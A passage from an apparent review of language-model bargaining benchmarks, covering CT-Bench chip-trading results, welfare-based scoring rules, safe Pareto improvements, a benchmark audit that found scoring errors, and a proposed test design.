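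Claude's payments went to the other players. The average payoff across all six models was 1.44, close to the maximum of 1.5, so the groups cooperated almost fully, but Claude lost heavily. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but the payoffs don't show exactly which terms it accepted or what it did under them.

The reason for the high Gemini scores is less clear. A player can earn more than the cooperative payoff by receiving payments or by defecting against a partner who cooperates, and the published averages don't separate the two. Defecting alone can be enough. Under mediation, which involves no payments, Claude averaged 2.08 in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation.

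Whatever its source, the advantage depended on having weaker partners. In a simulation where the more successful models gradually replaced the others, players could gain little at each other's expense once most of those remaining cooperated. The Gemini scores settled at 0.98 and 1.00, and Claude's rose to 0.80.

### When one side can walk away

In a typical negotiation, one side needs the deal more than the other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built the CT-Bench benchmark to test how language models handle this. Two players cross a 16-tile board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the corner tiles. Players who reach the goal get 20 points plus 5 for every chip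 left over, while those who don't get nothing.

On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, the red player can finish alone but the blue player can't. The prompts describe each player's best route and include instructions for both to be selfish and cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

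The asymmetric boards contain a bargaining problem. The shortest route takes six chips, so without trading the red player scores 70 and the blue player 0. If both finish by a shortest route, their scores add up to 140 whatever trades they make, which leaves them 70 points of gain to divide.

One fair-sounding division gives both players a final score of 70, but the red player gains nothing from it. Another gives both players the same gain, for final scores of 105 for red and 35 for blue. Under this second division, a blue player who needs one red chip would have to hand over eight blue chips. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, as this literature defines them, all select the second division, while the utilitarian rule ranks the two equally. But the blue player could reasonably object that the red player's advantage comes from a lucky arrangement of tiles and shouldn't count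 towards what the red player deserves.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on two versions of the game, with each model playing a copy of itself. In one version, the players swap chips directly. In the other, they promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can refuse when the time comes. In the version with promises and no contracts, no model left both players better off than playing alone on any asymmetric board.

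That result makes the models look worse at bargaining than they are. When the players could swap chips directly, both gained on 20% of the asymmetric boards, and on 42% with Llama 4 Maverick. With promises, the red player never receives blue chips to keep, so it can gain only by switching to a route that crosses blue tiles and getting its partner to spend more chips on those tiles than it spends for its partner in return. It has to plan a new route and a deal at the same time, so the failure is probably due in part to poor planning.

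The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, for up to eight turns, in one of three forms:

- In a **tile contract in code**, the players agree on which tiles each will pay for. A judge model turns the agreement into a short program, and the game carries it out.
- In a **tile contract in plain language**, they agree on the same kind of thing, but the conversation itself is the contract. The judge reads it at every turn to decide whether it covers the next move.
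- In a **points contract**, each player offers the other between 0 and 20 points, which change hands if the player making the offer reaches the goal.

The table gives averages over the six models. "Both finish" covers all 80 boards, and "both gain" covers the 40 asymmetric ones.

| Contract | Promises: both finish | Promises: both gain | Direct swaps: both finish | Direct swaps: both gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
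| None | 60% | 0% | 65% | 20% |
| Tiles, in code | 79% | 6% | 71% | 17% |
| Tiles, in plain language | 57% | 9% | 53% | 13% |
| Points | 62% | 10% | 66% | 26% |

The tile contract written in code helped the most players finish, but it rarely left both players better off. In the version with promises, it raised the blue player's average score on asymmetric boards by 68% but did not significantly change the red player's.

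In 49% of the tile contracts on asymmetric boards, the two players agreed to pay for the same number of tiles. If the red and blue players each pay for two of the other's steps, the red player still finishes with 70 points and the blue player gets all the gain. The contract looks even, but it doesn't account for what each player could have had without it. A red player following its instructions should have asked for more.

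Points contracts look much more one-sided. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the blue player needed a single red chip. The red player asked for 20 points, the blue player offered 5, and they agreed that the blue player would pay 18 and the red player would pay none. If both then finish by a shortest route, the red player gets 83 points and the blue player gets 57, which is 57 of the 70 points that the deal created. Even the maximum payment of 20 would have given the red player only 15 of those 70. Although only one player is paid, this contract divides the gains more equally than the even swap of tiles does.

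The red player also gained more when the players could see each other's position and chips. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, it came out 12.9 points ahead in the average contract with this information and 5.1 ahead without it. GPT-4.1 can evidently use a strong position when it has enough information to identify it. But the red player always opened the negotiation, which may explain some of its apparent bargaining power. Under points contracts, it got about 60% of the points even on boards where the players' positions were equal.

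Agreeing on terms was often not enough to complete a deal. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract every time, but in the version with promises, both players finished on 46% of boards, compared with 43% without a contract. A points contract rewards a player for helping its partner, but it doesn't transfer any chips. The players still have to promise to provide chips for each other's moves and then keep those promises.

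Plain-language contracts had a different problem. The models treated incomplete agreements as if they were complete, though they did not dispute the terms. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the average contract covered only about 1.3 tiles per player. Players who had signed a contract in code often arranged the rest as they went along, but those who had signed one in plain language made half as many further deals. Both players finished on only 46% of these boards with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract. When players with a plain-language contract turned down an offer, they nearly always gave the contract as a reason.

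### Do models that keep promises find better deals?

CT-Bench measures how often a model keeps its promises and how often it finds a deal that benefits both sides, which allows a rough test of whether one ability predicts the other. Both measurements come from games without contracts.

| Model | Promises kept | Asymmetric boards where both gained, with direct swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 10% |
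| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 7% |

The correlation between keeping agreements and finding deals that benefit both players is 0.28, which is weak and, with six models, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke a promise but seldom found such a deal. Qwen3-235B broke two in five of its promises but found these deals four times as often. This supports the validity criticism, because a test of whether models honour agreements would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for finding deals.

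The evidence is limited. Most of the figures come from one run per board. A model can also break a promise because it has run out of chips, or miss a good deal because it plans routes badly, so these failures don't always reflect how it bargains. All six models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones might plan well enough for differences in bargaining to show more clearly.

A smaller experiment gives some support to the opposing view. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen3-30B on the boards where each player needs the other. When GPT-4.1 played with Haiku without a contract, it averaged about 70 points and Haiku about 62. GPT-4.1 did better partly because it broke 28 of its promises, while Haiku kept all 81 of its own.

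GPT-4.1 scored almost nothing when paired with Qwen3-30B. When Qwen moved first, it accepted GPT-4.1's help with its moves and then broke 96 of its 102 promises. When Qwen moved second, it rejected offers that would have helped both players. With a tile contract enforced in code, the players had to keep their promises. GPT-4.1 then averaged 54 points when it moved first and 48.5 when it moved second, and Qwen also did well.

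The models could evidently agree on acceptable terms with an unfamiliar partner, and the main obstacle was that one of them didn't keep its word, which social-dilemma tests are designed to detect. If most real dealings between agents are like this, with both sides equally dependent and an obvious exchange available, the standard benchmarks measure much of what matters. But the researchers didn't test mixed pairs on the asymmetric boards, where the partners might also have disagreed about a fair price.

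### Reaching agreement by giving way

A model can also avoid disputes by asking for little. The bargaining table, where Aharon and colleagues paired language models with people, shows when this works. If both players assign a disc to the same side, that side gets the disc's value, but if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value.

One of the boards has five discs. Two, worth 3 each, are closer to the blue player, and three, worth 3, 1 and 2, are closer to the other player. Any assignment that both players choose is an equilibrium, so there are 32 of them, and all are Pareto-optimal because the total is always 12. Formally, this is a bargaining problem with plenty of room for conflict. But the most obvious assignment, which gives each player the discs nearest to them, is also equal, with 6 for each player.

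The low penalty encourages greedy claims. Suppose a partner gives up a disc with probability *q*. Claiming the disc earns an average of *q* − 0.2(1 − *q*) times its value. Leaving it to the partner earns an average of −0.2*q* times its value, since the players also lose 20% if each assigns the disc to the other. A selfish player should therefore claim any disc that its partner would give up more than one time in seven.

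Here are the average points of gpt-oss-20b (the smaller model) and gpt-oss-120b (the larger one) against the recorded choices of 93 students, under three prompts:

| Prompt | Smaller model | Its human partner | Larger model | Its human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |

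When the models were given only the rules, the joint score was 47.3 with the smaller model and 60.6 with the larger one, and nearly all of the gain went to the human partner. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes but no better at earning points for itself. Both models earned more for themselves when told to care about the joint payoff than when told to care only about their own. Presumably the selfish prompt made them claim discs that people rarely gave up.

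More reasoning made little difference. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the model's own score from 28.2 to 29.0 and lowered its partner's from 24.9 to 24.6, averaged over both models.

These results weaken the criticism somewhat. At least one model can settle a real conflict of interest with strangers without exchanging messages. But this is one of the easier bargaining problems, because the layout suggests a division and recorded partners can't take advantage of a model that concedes too readily.

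Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, looked more closely at how players reach their deals. In their game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has different, private values for the other colours. The players take turns proposing a trade, for a total of nine proposals. If both other players accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

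The players were 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a "Bayesian" program written for the game. The program estimates what chips are worth to the others from the offers they accept and reject, and proposes the trade with the highest expected profit. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o 62%.

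GPT-4o bargains differently from people, though those two numbers alone might suggest otherwise. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often rejected their offers. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss to themselves, and the other models usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered and were often rejected, but they still achieved between 74% and 80% of the possible gain, the most of any group.

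Generous and tough traders can reach similar totals because the price of a trade doesn't affect the total gain. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to a buyer, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. At a price of one green chip, the owner gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.40. At a price of two, the owner gains $0.80 and the buyer loses $0.10. The total gain is $0.70 either way. A group whose members all overpay can therefore do as well on average as a group of careful negotiators, because each overpayment goes to another member.

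Giving up too much in a trade becomes a problem when the other side doesn't do the same. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding partners could exploit such concessions. They could have measured how much by having GPT-4o play with two of the Bayesian programs and recording what each player gained. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may well ask for more. But CT-Bench found a similar habit in later models, where the stronger players often agreed to even swaps that gained them nothing.

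## How should a bargaining test be scored?

A trade that gains the stronger player nothing can still get a perfect score, depending on what the benchmark counts. CT-Bench, a game in which two players trade coloured chips to cross a board, illustrates this because Wyse and colleagues report several scores for the same games.

### The same trade under different scores

On CT-Bench's asymmetric boards, the red player can always score 70 alone, while the blue player scores nothing without a trade. Each board has only seven red tiles, and a red route longer than the minimum of six moves would have to cross all of them. On a 4×4 board, such a route always passes next to itself, so the red player can take a six-move shortcut over the same tiles.

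If both players finish by a shortest route, they have 140 points between them, the most that any pair can get. Suppose the blue player needs one red chip. All they have to settle is how many blue chips it costs:

| Price of one red chip | Red's score | Blue's score | Joint reward, as a share of 140 | Inequality (Gini) | Red's gain | Blue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
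| 1 blue chip | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 blue chips | 75 | 65 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5 | 65 |
| 8 blue chips | 105 | 35 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 blue chips | 115 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 45 | 25 |

(The Gini coefficient here is the difference between the two scores divided by twice their sum, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.)

All four deals have the same joint reward, and they would also have the same cooperation rate, such as the share of promises that players keep. When a model plays a copy of itself, the average score per player is 70 in every deal, because one copy gains whatever the other gives up.

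The Gini coefficient does separate the deals, but it ranks the one-for-one swap first, the only one of the four deals from which the red player gains nothing. This is because it compares final scores and does not account for what each player could have had alone. A designer who uses it therefore accepts the blue player's argument that a lucky position shouldn't count, which is a reasonable position but not a neutral one.

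Wyse and colleagues also record whether both players beat their no-deal scores. This measure catches the one-for-one swap but gives the same result for prices of two, eight and ten chips. Only the last two columns, which give each player's gain over no deal, show both whether a deal was worth making and who gained more from it.

Llama 4 Maverick's results show that joint reward can be high even when the two players don't both gain. In the version of the game with promises and no contracts, its joint reward was 0.97 of the maximum, the highest of the six models. Half of the 80 boards are asymmetric, so even if Maverick reached the maximum on all the others, it must have averaged at least 0.94 on these, or about 132 points out of 140. Yet on every asymmetric board, at least one of its two copies did no better than it would have done alone. When the players swapped chips directly, Maverick's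 joint reward fell to 0.91, but both copies gained on 42% of the asymmetric boards. Someone who looked only at joint reward would conclude that Maverick bargained slightly better with promises.

The choice of score also changes how the models rank. With direct swaps, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B had nearly the same joint reward (0.86 and 0.84), but both copies of the model gained on 15% of asymmetric boards with Scout and on 40% with Qwen. Wyse and colleagues also counted "bad" trades, which bring no net benefit to a player who doesn't need to trade. The two Llama models made far more of these than the other models did, despite being prompted to be selfish. Their joint rewards were high partly because one copy gave chips away to the other.

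### A score that accepts several rules

Joint reward is the utilitarian rule used as a score. A designer who doesn't want to commit to one welfare function can use the normalised score that Stastny and colleagues proposed. For each welfare function *w* on a list, it calculates

(*w*(outcome) − *w*(no deal)) / (*w*(best possible outcome) − *w*(no deal))

and then keeps the highest of the results. An outcome therefore scores 1 if it is the best possible under any rule on the list.

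The table below applies this to the asymmetric concert game, where Bach pays (4, 1), Stravinsky pays (2, 2) and a mismatch pays nothing. The list contains the sum of the payoffs, which is at most 5, and the payoff of the worse-off player, which is at most 2. (In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues used the sum and an inequity-averse rule.)

| Average payoffs | By the sum | By the worse-off player | Normalised score |
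|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), always Bach | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2), always Stravinsky | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1.5), an even mixture | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0), no match | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score serves its main purpose well, giving full marks to agents that settle on either concert and zero to agents that keep going to different ones. It also penalizes plain greed. In the lopsided example from the first section, with equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second scores only 0.48 if both players get zero when they fail to agree.

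The score still depends on which rules are on the list. The even mixture gets 0.90 here only because the list omits the Nash rule, which ranks it first. Adding that rule would raise its score to 1. The score also depends on the fallback, the outcome that counts as zero. In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues use an outcome where both agents stand still and collect nothing. Agents that ignored each other and picked up their own coins would presumably do better, so a score of 0.12 may be worse than no cooperation.

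The normalised score doesn't show when one side simply gives in. A row player who wants Bach but always goes along with a partner who insists on Stravinsky scores 1, the same as if the two had split their evenings by a rule on the list or the row player had won. A benchmark that ranked agents by this score would favour those that never hold out against a stubborn partner.

A benchmark can fix this by also reporting where each player's payoff lies between that player's worst and best payoffs among the Pareto-optimal outcomes, with 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. In the concert game, the row player's range is 2 to 4 and the column player's is 1 to 2. If both always go to Bach, the row player scores 1 and the column player scores 0. Always going to Stravinsky reverses these scores, and an even mixture of the two gives each player 0.5. If they never match, both score −1, meaning each is worse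 off than if it had given in completely.

### Is giving in a skill?

An agent that scores 0 on this scale has got the worst deal on offer, which is still better than no deal. To judge how well it bargained, we need to know whether it could have got more.

Stastny and colleagues treated flexibility as an ability when they built tit-for-tat agents that accept any of several welfare functions. Before punishing a partner for defecting, these agents check whether the partner is just following a different welfare function.

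These agents avoided deadlock in the concert game whenever their lists overlapped, but the asymmetric Coin Game gave less uniform results. These are the normalised scores for agents from different training runs:

| | Column agent utilitarian | Column agent inequity-averse | Column agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Row agent inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
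| **Row agent accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The pairing that scored 0.12 improves to 0.69 if the column agent becomes flexible, and to 0.91 if the row agent does instead. Part of the difference is that two utilitarian agents score only 0.82 together, so a flexible partner of a utilitarian agent can't be expected to do much better. In both cases the flexible agent ends up following its partner's rule, and the table doesn't show how much it loses by doing so.

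The working draft from March 2021 makes the cost visible. There, Stastny and colleagues let the agents talk before the concert game. Each announces which welfare functions it is willing to follow. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a rule at random from the overlap and both follow it. If not, each falls back on its own favourite, which is the utilitarian rule for the row player and the inequity-averse rule for the column player. The average payoffs were:

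| | Column announces utilitarian | Column announces inequity-averse | Column announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row announces utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row announces inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players announce both rules, they never deadlock. But this isn't an equilibrium, because the row player would get 4 instead of 3 by announcing only the utilitarian rule, and the column player would get 2 instead of 1.5 by announcing only the other rule. Neither player has any reason to announce only the rule that favours the other side, so each chooses between insisting on their own rule and being flexible by announcing both. This choice has the payoffs of Chicken, where insisting is best against a flexible partner and worst against one who also insists.

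So the announcements replace one bargaining problem with a milder one. In the equilibrium where the players randomise, each insists one time in three, and they deadlock one time in nine. Without announcements, the randomising players failed to coordinate five times in nine. The announcements double their average payoffs, from (1.33, 0.67) to (2.67, 1.33).

Stastny and colleagues compared this with a pure coordination game, in which both players get 1 for any match. In that game, announcing that you will accept anything is never worse than being choosy. Flexibility can hurt a player only when the players want different things, so a test without such a conflict would reward flexibility and never penalize it.

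The same table shows that a benchmark designer's choice of partners can determine whether flexibility looks like a skill or a weakness. Suppose a share *s* of the column players insist on the inequity-averse rule and the rest are flexible. A row player who insists on the utilitarian rule averages 4(1 − *s*), and a flexible one averages 3 − *s*. If one partner in five insists, insisting scores higher, 3.2 to 2.8. If half of them insist, flexibility scores higher, 2.5 to 2. The two are equal when one partner in three insists.

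Agents can also be flexible to different degrees. Suppose the two players redraw their rules after every mismatch, and the column player draws each of the two rules half the time. If the row player does the same, it averages 3 once they match. If it draws the utilitarian rule nine times in ten, it averages 3.8 and waits no longer for a match. But if the column player then draws the other rule nine times in ten, the row player's average returns to 3, and the two mismatch between four and five times on average before they agree.

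### Why flexibility can't be free

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design removes this trade-off. Their argument starts from a limit on the tit-for-tat agents. In equilibrium, an agent whose partner follows a different rule earns at most what it would have earned by adopting the partner's rule. In the concert game, a row agent that favours Bach and a column agent that favours Stravinsky can therefore get at most (2, 1). The efficiency measure used earlier, the row player's payoff plus twice the column player's, is then at most 4 out of a possible 6, so at least a third of the value is lost. The agents would reach this limit by meeting at Bach on a third of the evenings, meeting at Stravinsky on another third, and missing each other on the rest.

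An agent that does better than this with partners who follow the other rule must give those partners more than they would get by accepting the agent's rule. That gives partners who would otherwise have accepted the agent's rule a reason to insist on their own. Stastny and colleagues call this exploitability, and it would remain even if the agents could talk and coordinate perfectly.

The limit is a best case. If each agent permanently punishes every departure from its own rule, they end up punishing each other, and in the concert game both get nothing.

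An exploitable agent is not necessarily badly designed. Against a partner who will never change, giving in earns the row player 2 instead of 0. The agent loses out with partners who would have agreed to Bach but learn that they can get their way by insisting. An agent that could tell the two kinds of partner apart would do better than one that always gives in or never does. A test can measure that skill only if it includes both kinds.

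### A floor under failed talks

Some researchers look for ways to make bargaining breakdowns less harmful without making either side easier to exploit. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a change to how agents play that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. For example, two sides about to fight over a territory might instead agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would, without the fighting.

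DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study bargaining between agents that can read each other's code before they act. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, and then both principals get nothing.

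Their solution is a program that renegotiates:

1. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans.
2. If that outcome could be improved for both, it compares the alternatives that each side has said it would accept.
3. If the lists overlap, both sides switch to an outcome in the overlap. If they don't, the original plans stand.

In the example, the assistants could agree in advance to fall back on the third slot whenever they clash. Choosing the fallback partly reopens the original dispute, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will always be willing to renegotiate at least far enough for each to get its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. Those payoffs are (1, 1) in the scheduling example and (2, 1) in the concert game. The concert game payoffs are the same as the limit in the previous argument, and they score zero for both players on the scale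 from worst to best deal.

A player who insists and ends up at this floor gets no more than it would have got by giving in, so offering the floor doesn't reward a partner for insisting. The proof assumes each player expects that offering to renegotiate won't be punished or lead the other side to withdraw any offers. It also assumes that an indifferent player accepts more outcomes rather than fewer.

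DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that nothing better than the floor is guaranteed. Even with many rounds of renegotiation, each side may keep its concessions tiny because it expects the other to make a large one at the end.

The floor guarantees more in some games than in others. In the Nash demand game, each player's worst efficient outcome is for the other to get all 100 tokens, so the floor is (0, 0) and guarantees neither player anything.

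The floor could also change what players do. If deadlock in the announcement table gave payoffs of (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), a player would never do worse by insisting than by being flexible, and would do better against a flexible partner. Both players might then insist and get (2, 1), even though they would have got (3, 1.5) if both had been flexible. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes each player's beliefs about the other stay fixed. Safe Pareto improvements can prevent the worst failures, but the players still have to settle who gets what.

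### When the recorded moves aren't the model's moves

All of these scores assume that the data record what the agents chose. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reexamined the raw transcripts from their own benchmark of 1,855 games among seven models and found that this assumption was false for some models.

The experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the software that read the answers recorded a fixed move instead, without warning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that move was to defect. Of the 1,920 moves recorded for Kimi K2 in this game, 1,498 were empty answers counted as defection. The first version of the paper ranked Kimi K2 as a leading model and described its play as well-timed strategic defection.

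The error affected other results. Among genuine answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% over the course of a game, but with the empty answers included it appeared to fall to 76%. Models that had played against the empty answers also got the wrong ratings. In an auction game, the fixed move was the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

The benchmark also compared models with the wrong equilibrium. In a bluffing game, each player gets a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. The first version set a target of bluffing 34% of the time for players with low numbers (1 to 3), and reported that the models came within 4% of it. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived this target from payoffs that differed from the game's. When they solved the actual game, they found an equilibrium in which players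 always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. The correct target for players with low numbers is two thirds, and one third is the rate for all players together. The models had seemed to approach 34% largely because the benchmark replaced empty answers with a fixed move, which in this game is never a bluff. In genuine answers, the bluffing rate ended at about 52%.

A third correction matters for anyone correlating abilities across games. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between two abilities, which looked like a strong trade-off. Using only valid data left four models and a correlation of −0.36, with an uncertainty interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim and said their data couldn't answer the question.

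Scoring errors could distort a bargaining benchmark just as easily. A model that runs out of tokens and returns an empty answer looks stubborn if the software treats that answer as a refusal, and generous if the software treats it as acceptance or as a demand for nothing.

### The same payoffs in a different story

A model's moves can also depend on how the researcher describes the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways. With low numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time whatever the description. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the game came as a story and 65% to 67% when it came as a formal or bare list of rules. The story was the only version to use the word "bluff", and the others displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. (The first version had reported no bluffing at all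 under the new descriptions, because of another software error.)

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, in which models played the same games either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. They had to read the cooperation rates off published charts, and the models are old, so the numbers are mainly useful as a warning:

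| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: business | Prisoner's dilemma: friends | Chicken: business | Chicken: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 14% | 93% |

The Chicken results matter most here because Chicken is a bargaining problem in which cooperating means giving way. GPT-4 never gave way in the business story and nearly always did in the story about friends. A benchmark that used only one of these stories would have made GPT-4 seem either unwilling to give way or too ready to do so.

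Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that is 1 if a model's choices have the same distribution under both stories and 0 if the choices never overlap. For the prisoner's dilemma figures above, the score is 0.05 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for GPT-3.5. The researchers point out that a high score doesn't mean a model plays well, since a model that ignored the game would score 1. The score should therefore be reported alongside a measure of bargaining rather than replace it.

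### A test specification

A test can avoid these problems in a simple environment, but it needs a few closely matched games, partners whose behaviour the designer knows, and separate scores for each side.

**Games.** The first four games below cover every combination of a temptation to defect and a dispute over terms. The fifth adds offers.

| Game | Temptation to defect? | Do impartial rules disagree? |
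|---|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which the row player gets 2 instead of 0 for defecting alone | Yes | Yes |
| Concert game in which both concerts pay (2, 2) | No | No |
| Concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) | No | Yes |
| Sale of one red chip for 1 to 10 blue chips, with no-deal scores of 70 and 0 | No | Yes |

The chip sale keeps the bargaining from CT-Bench but removes the route planning, which may have caused many of the failures there. The players take turns making offers for up to eight turns, and deals are binding. The other games are each played once with messages and once without. They last 20 rounds, but the players aren't told this. Every agent plays both seats so that the advantage of a strong position isn't mistaken for skill.

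Each agent plays with a copy of itself, other models, and a set of scripted partners. For each defensible rule, one scripted partner should insist on that rule. The set should also include a partner that accepts any of these rules, one that insists on a rule for a while and then gives way, and one that demands an outcome no impartial rule supports. Results for each partner should appear separately, since an average depends on how many partners are stubborn.

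Simple strategies with known results show whether the scripts can tell good bargaining from bad. Here are the row player's average payoffs over 20 rounds of the asymmetric concert game:

| Row player's strategy | Partner always chooses Stravinsky | Partner gives way after 5 misses | Partner always chooses Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bach until six misses, then Stravinsky | 1.4 | 3 | 4 |

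The third strategy does best on average because it holds out long enough to learn whether its partner will give way. Always giving way fails completely with a partner who is trying to be generous. The middle column shows why joint reward is the wrong score. Against the partner who gives way after five misses, a row player that holds out earns 3 instead of the 2 it would get by choosing Stravinsky at once, but the pair's total falls from 4 per round to 3.75. The scripted partner's patience should vary from game to game so that developers can't train an agent to wait exactly one round longer than the partner does.

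For each game, seat and partner, the benchmark should report how often the players agreed, each player's gain over no deal, and where each player's payoff lay between its worst and best efficient deal. The normalised score is a useful summary of breakdowns, provided the designer lists the welfare functions used and defines "no deal". Combining these numbers into one would hide the difference between an agent that deadlocks half the time and one that always gives in.

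**Controls.** The software should mark empty or unreadable answers as missing and never replace them with a move. If more than a few per cent are missing, the designer should rerun the model with a larger token limit before interpreting its results. The designer should also compute the equilibria from the code that runs the game, and run the simple strategies above through the whole system to check that they get the expected scores. Each model should answer a few questions about who gets what in the payoff table, so that a misreading isn't mistaken for a bargaining style.

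Each game needs at least three descriptions, such as a bare table, a business story and a story about friends. The order and names of the options should be shuffled separately for each player. A result that holds under only one description should be reported as specific to that description.

A bargaining test also needs enough games. Estimating an agreement rate to within five percentage points takes about 385. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated that distinguishing a 57% chance of winning from an even chance takes at least 356 games per pair of models, but their benchmark had 10 to 18. They could correct their errors only because they had kept every raw answer, so anyone building a new benchmark should store the transcripts and publish them with the scores.
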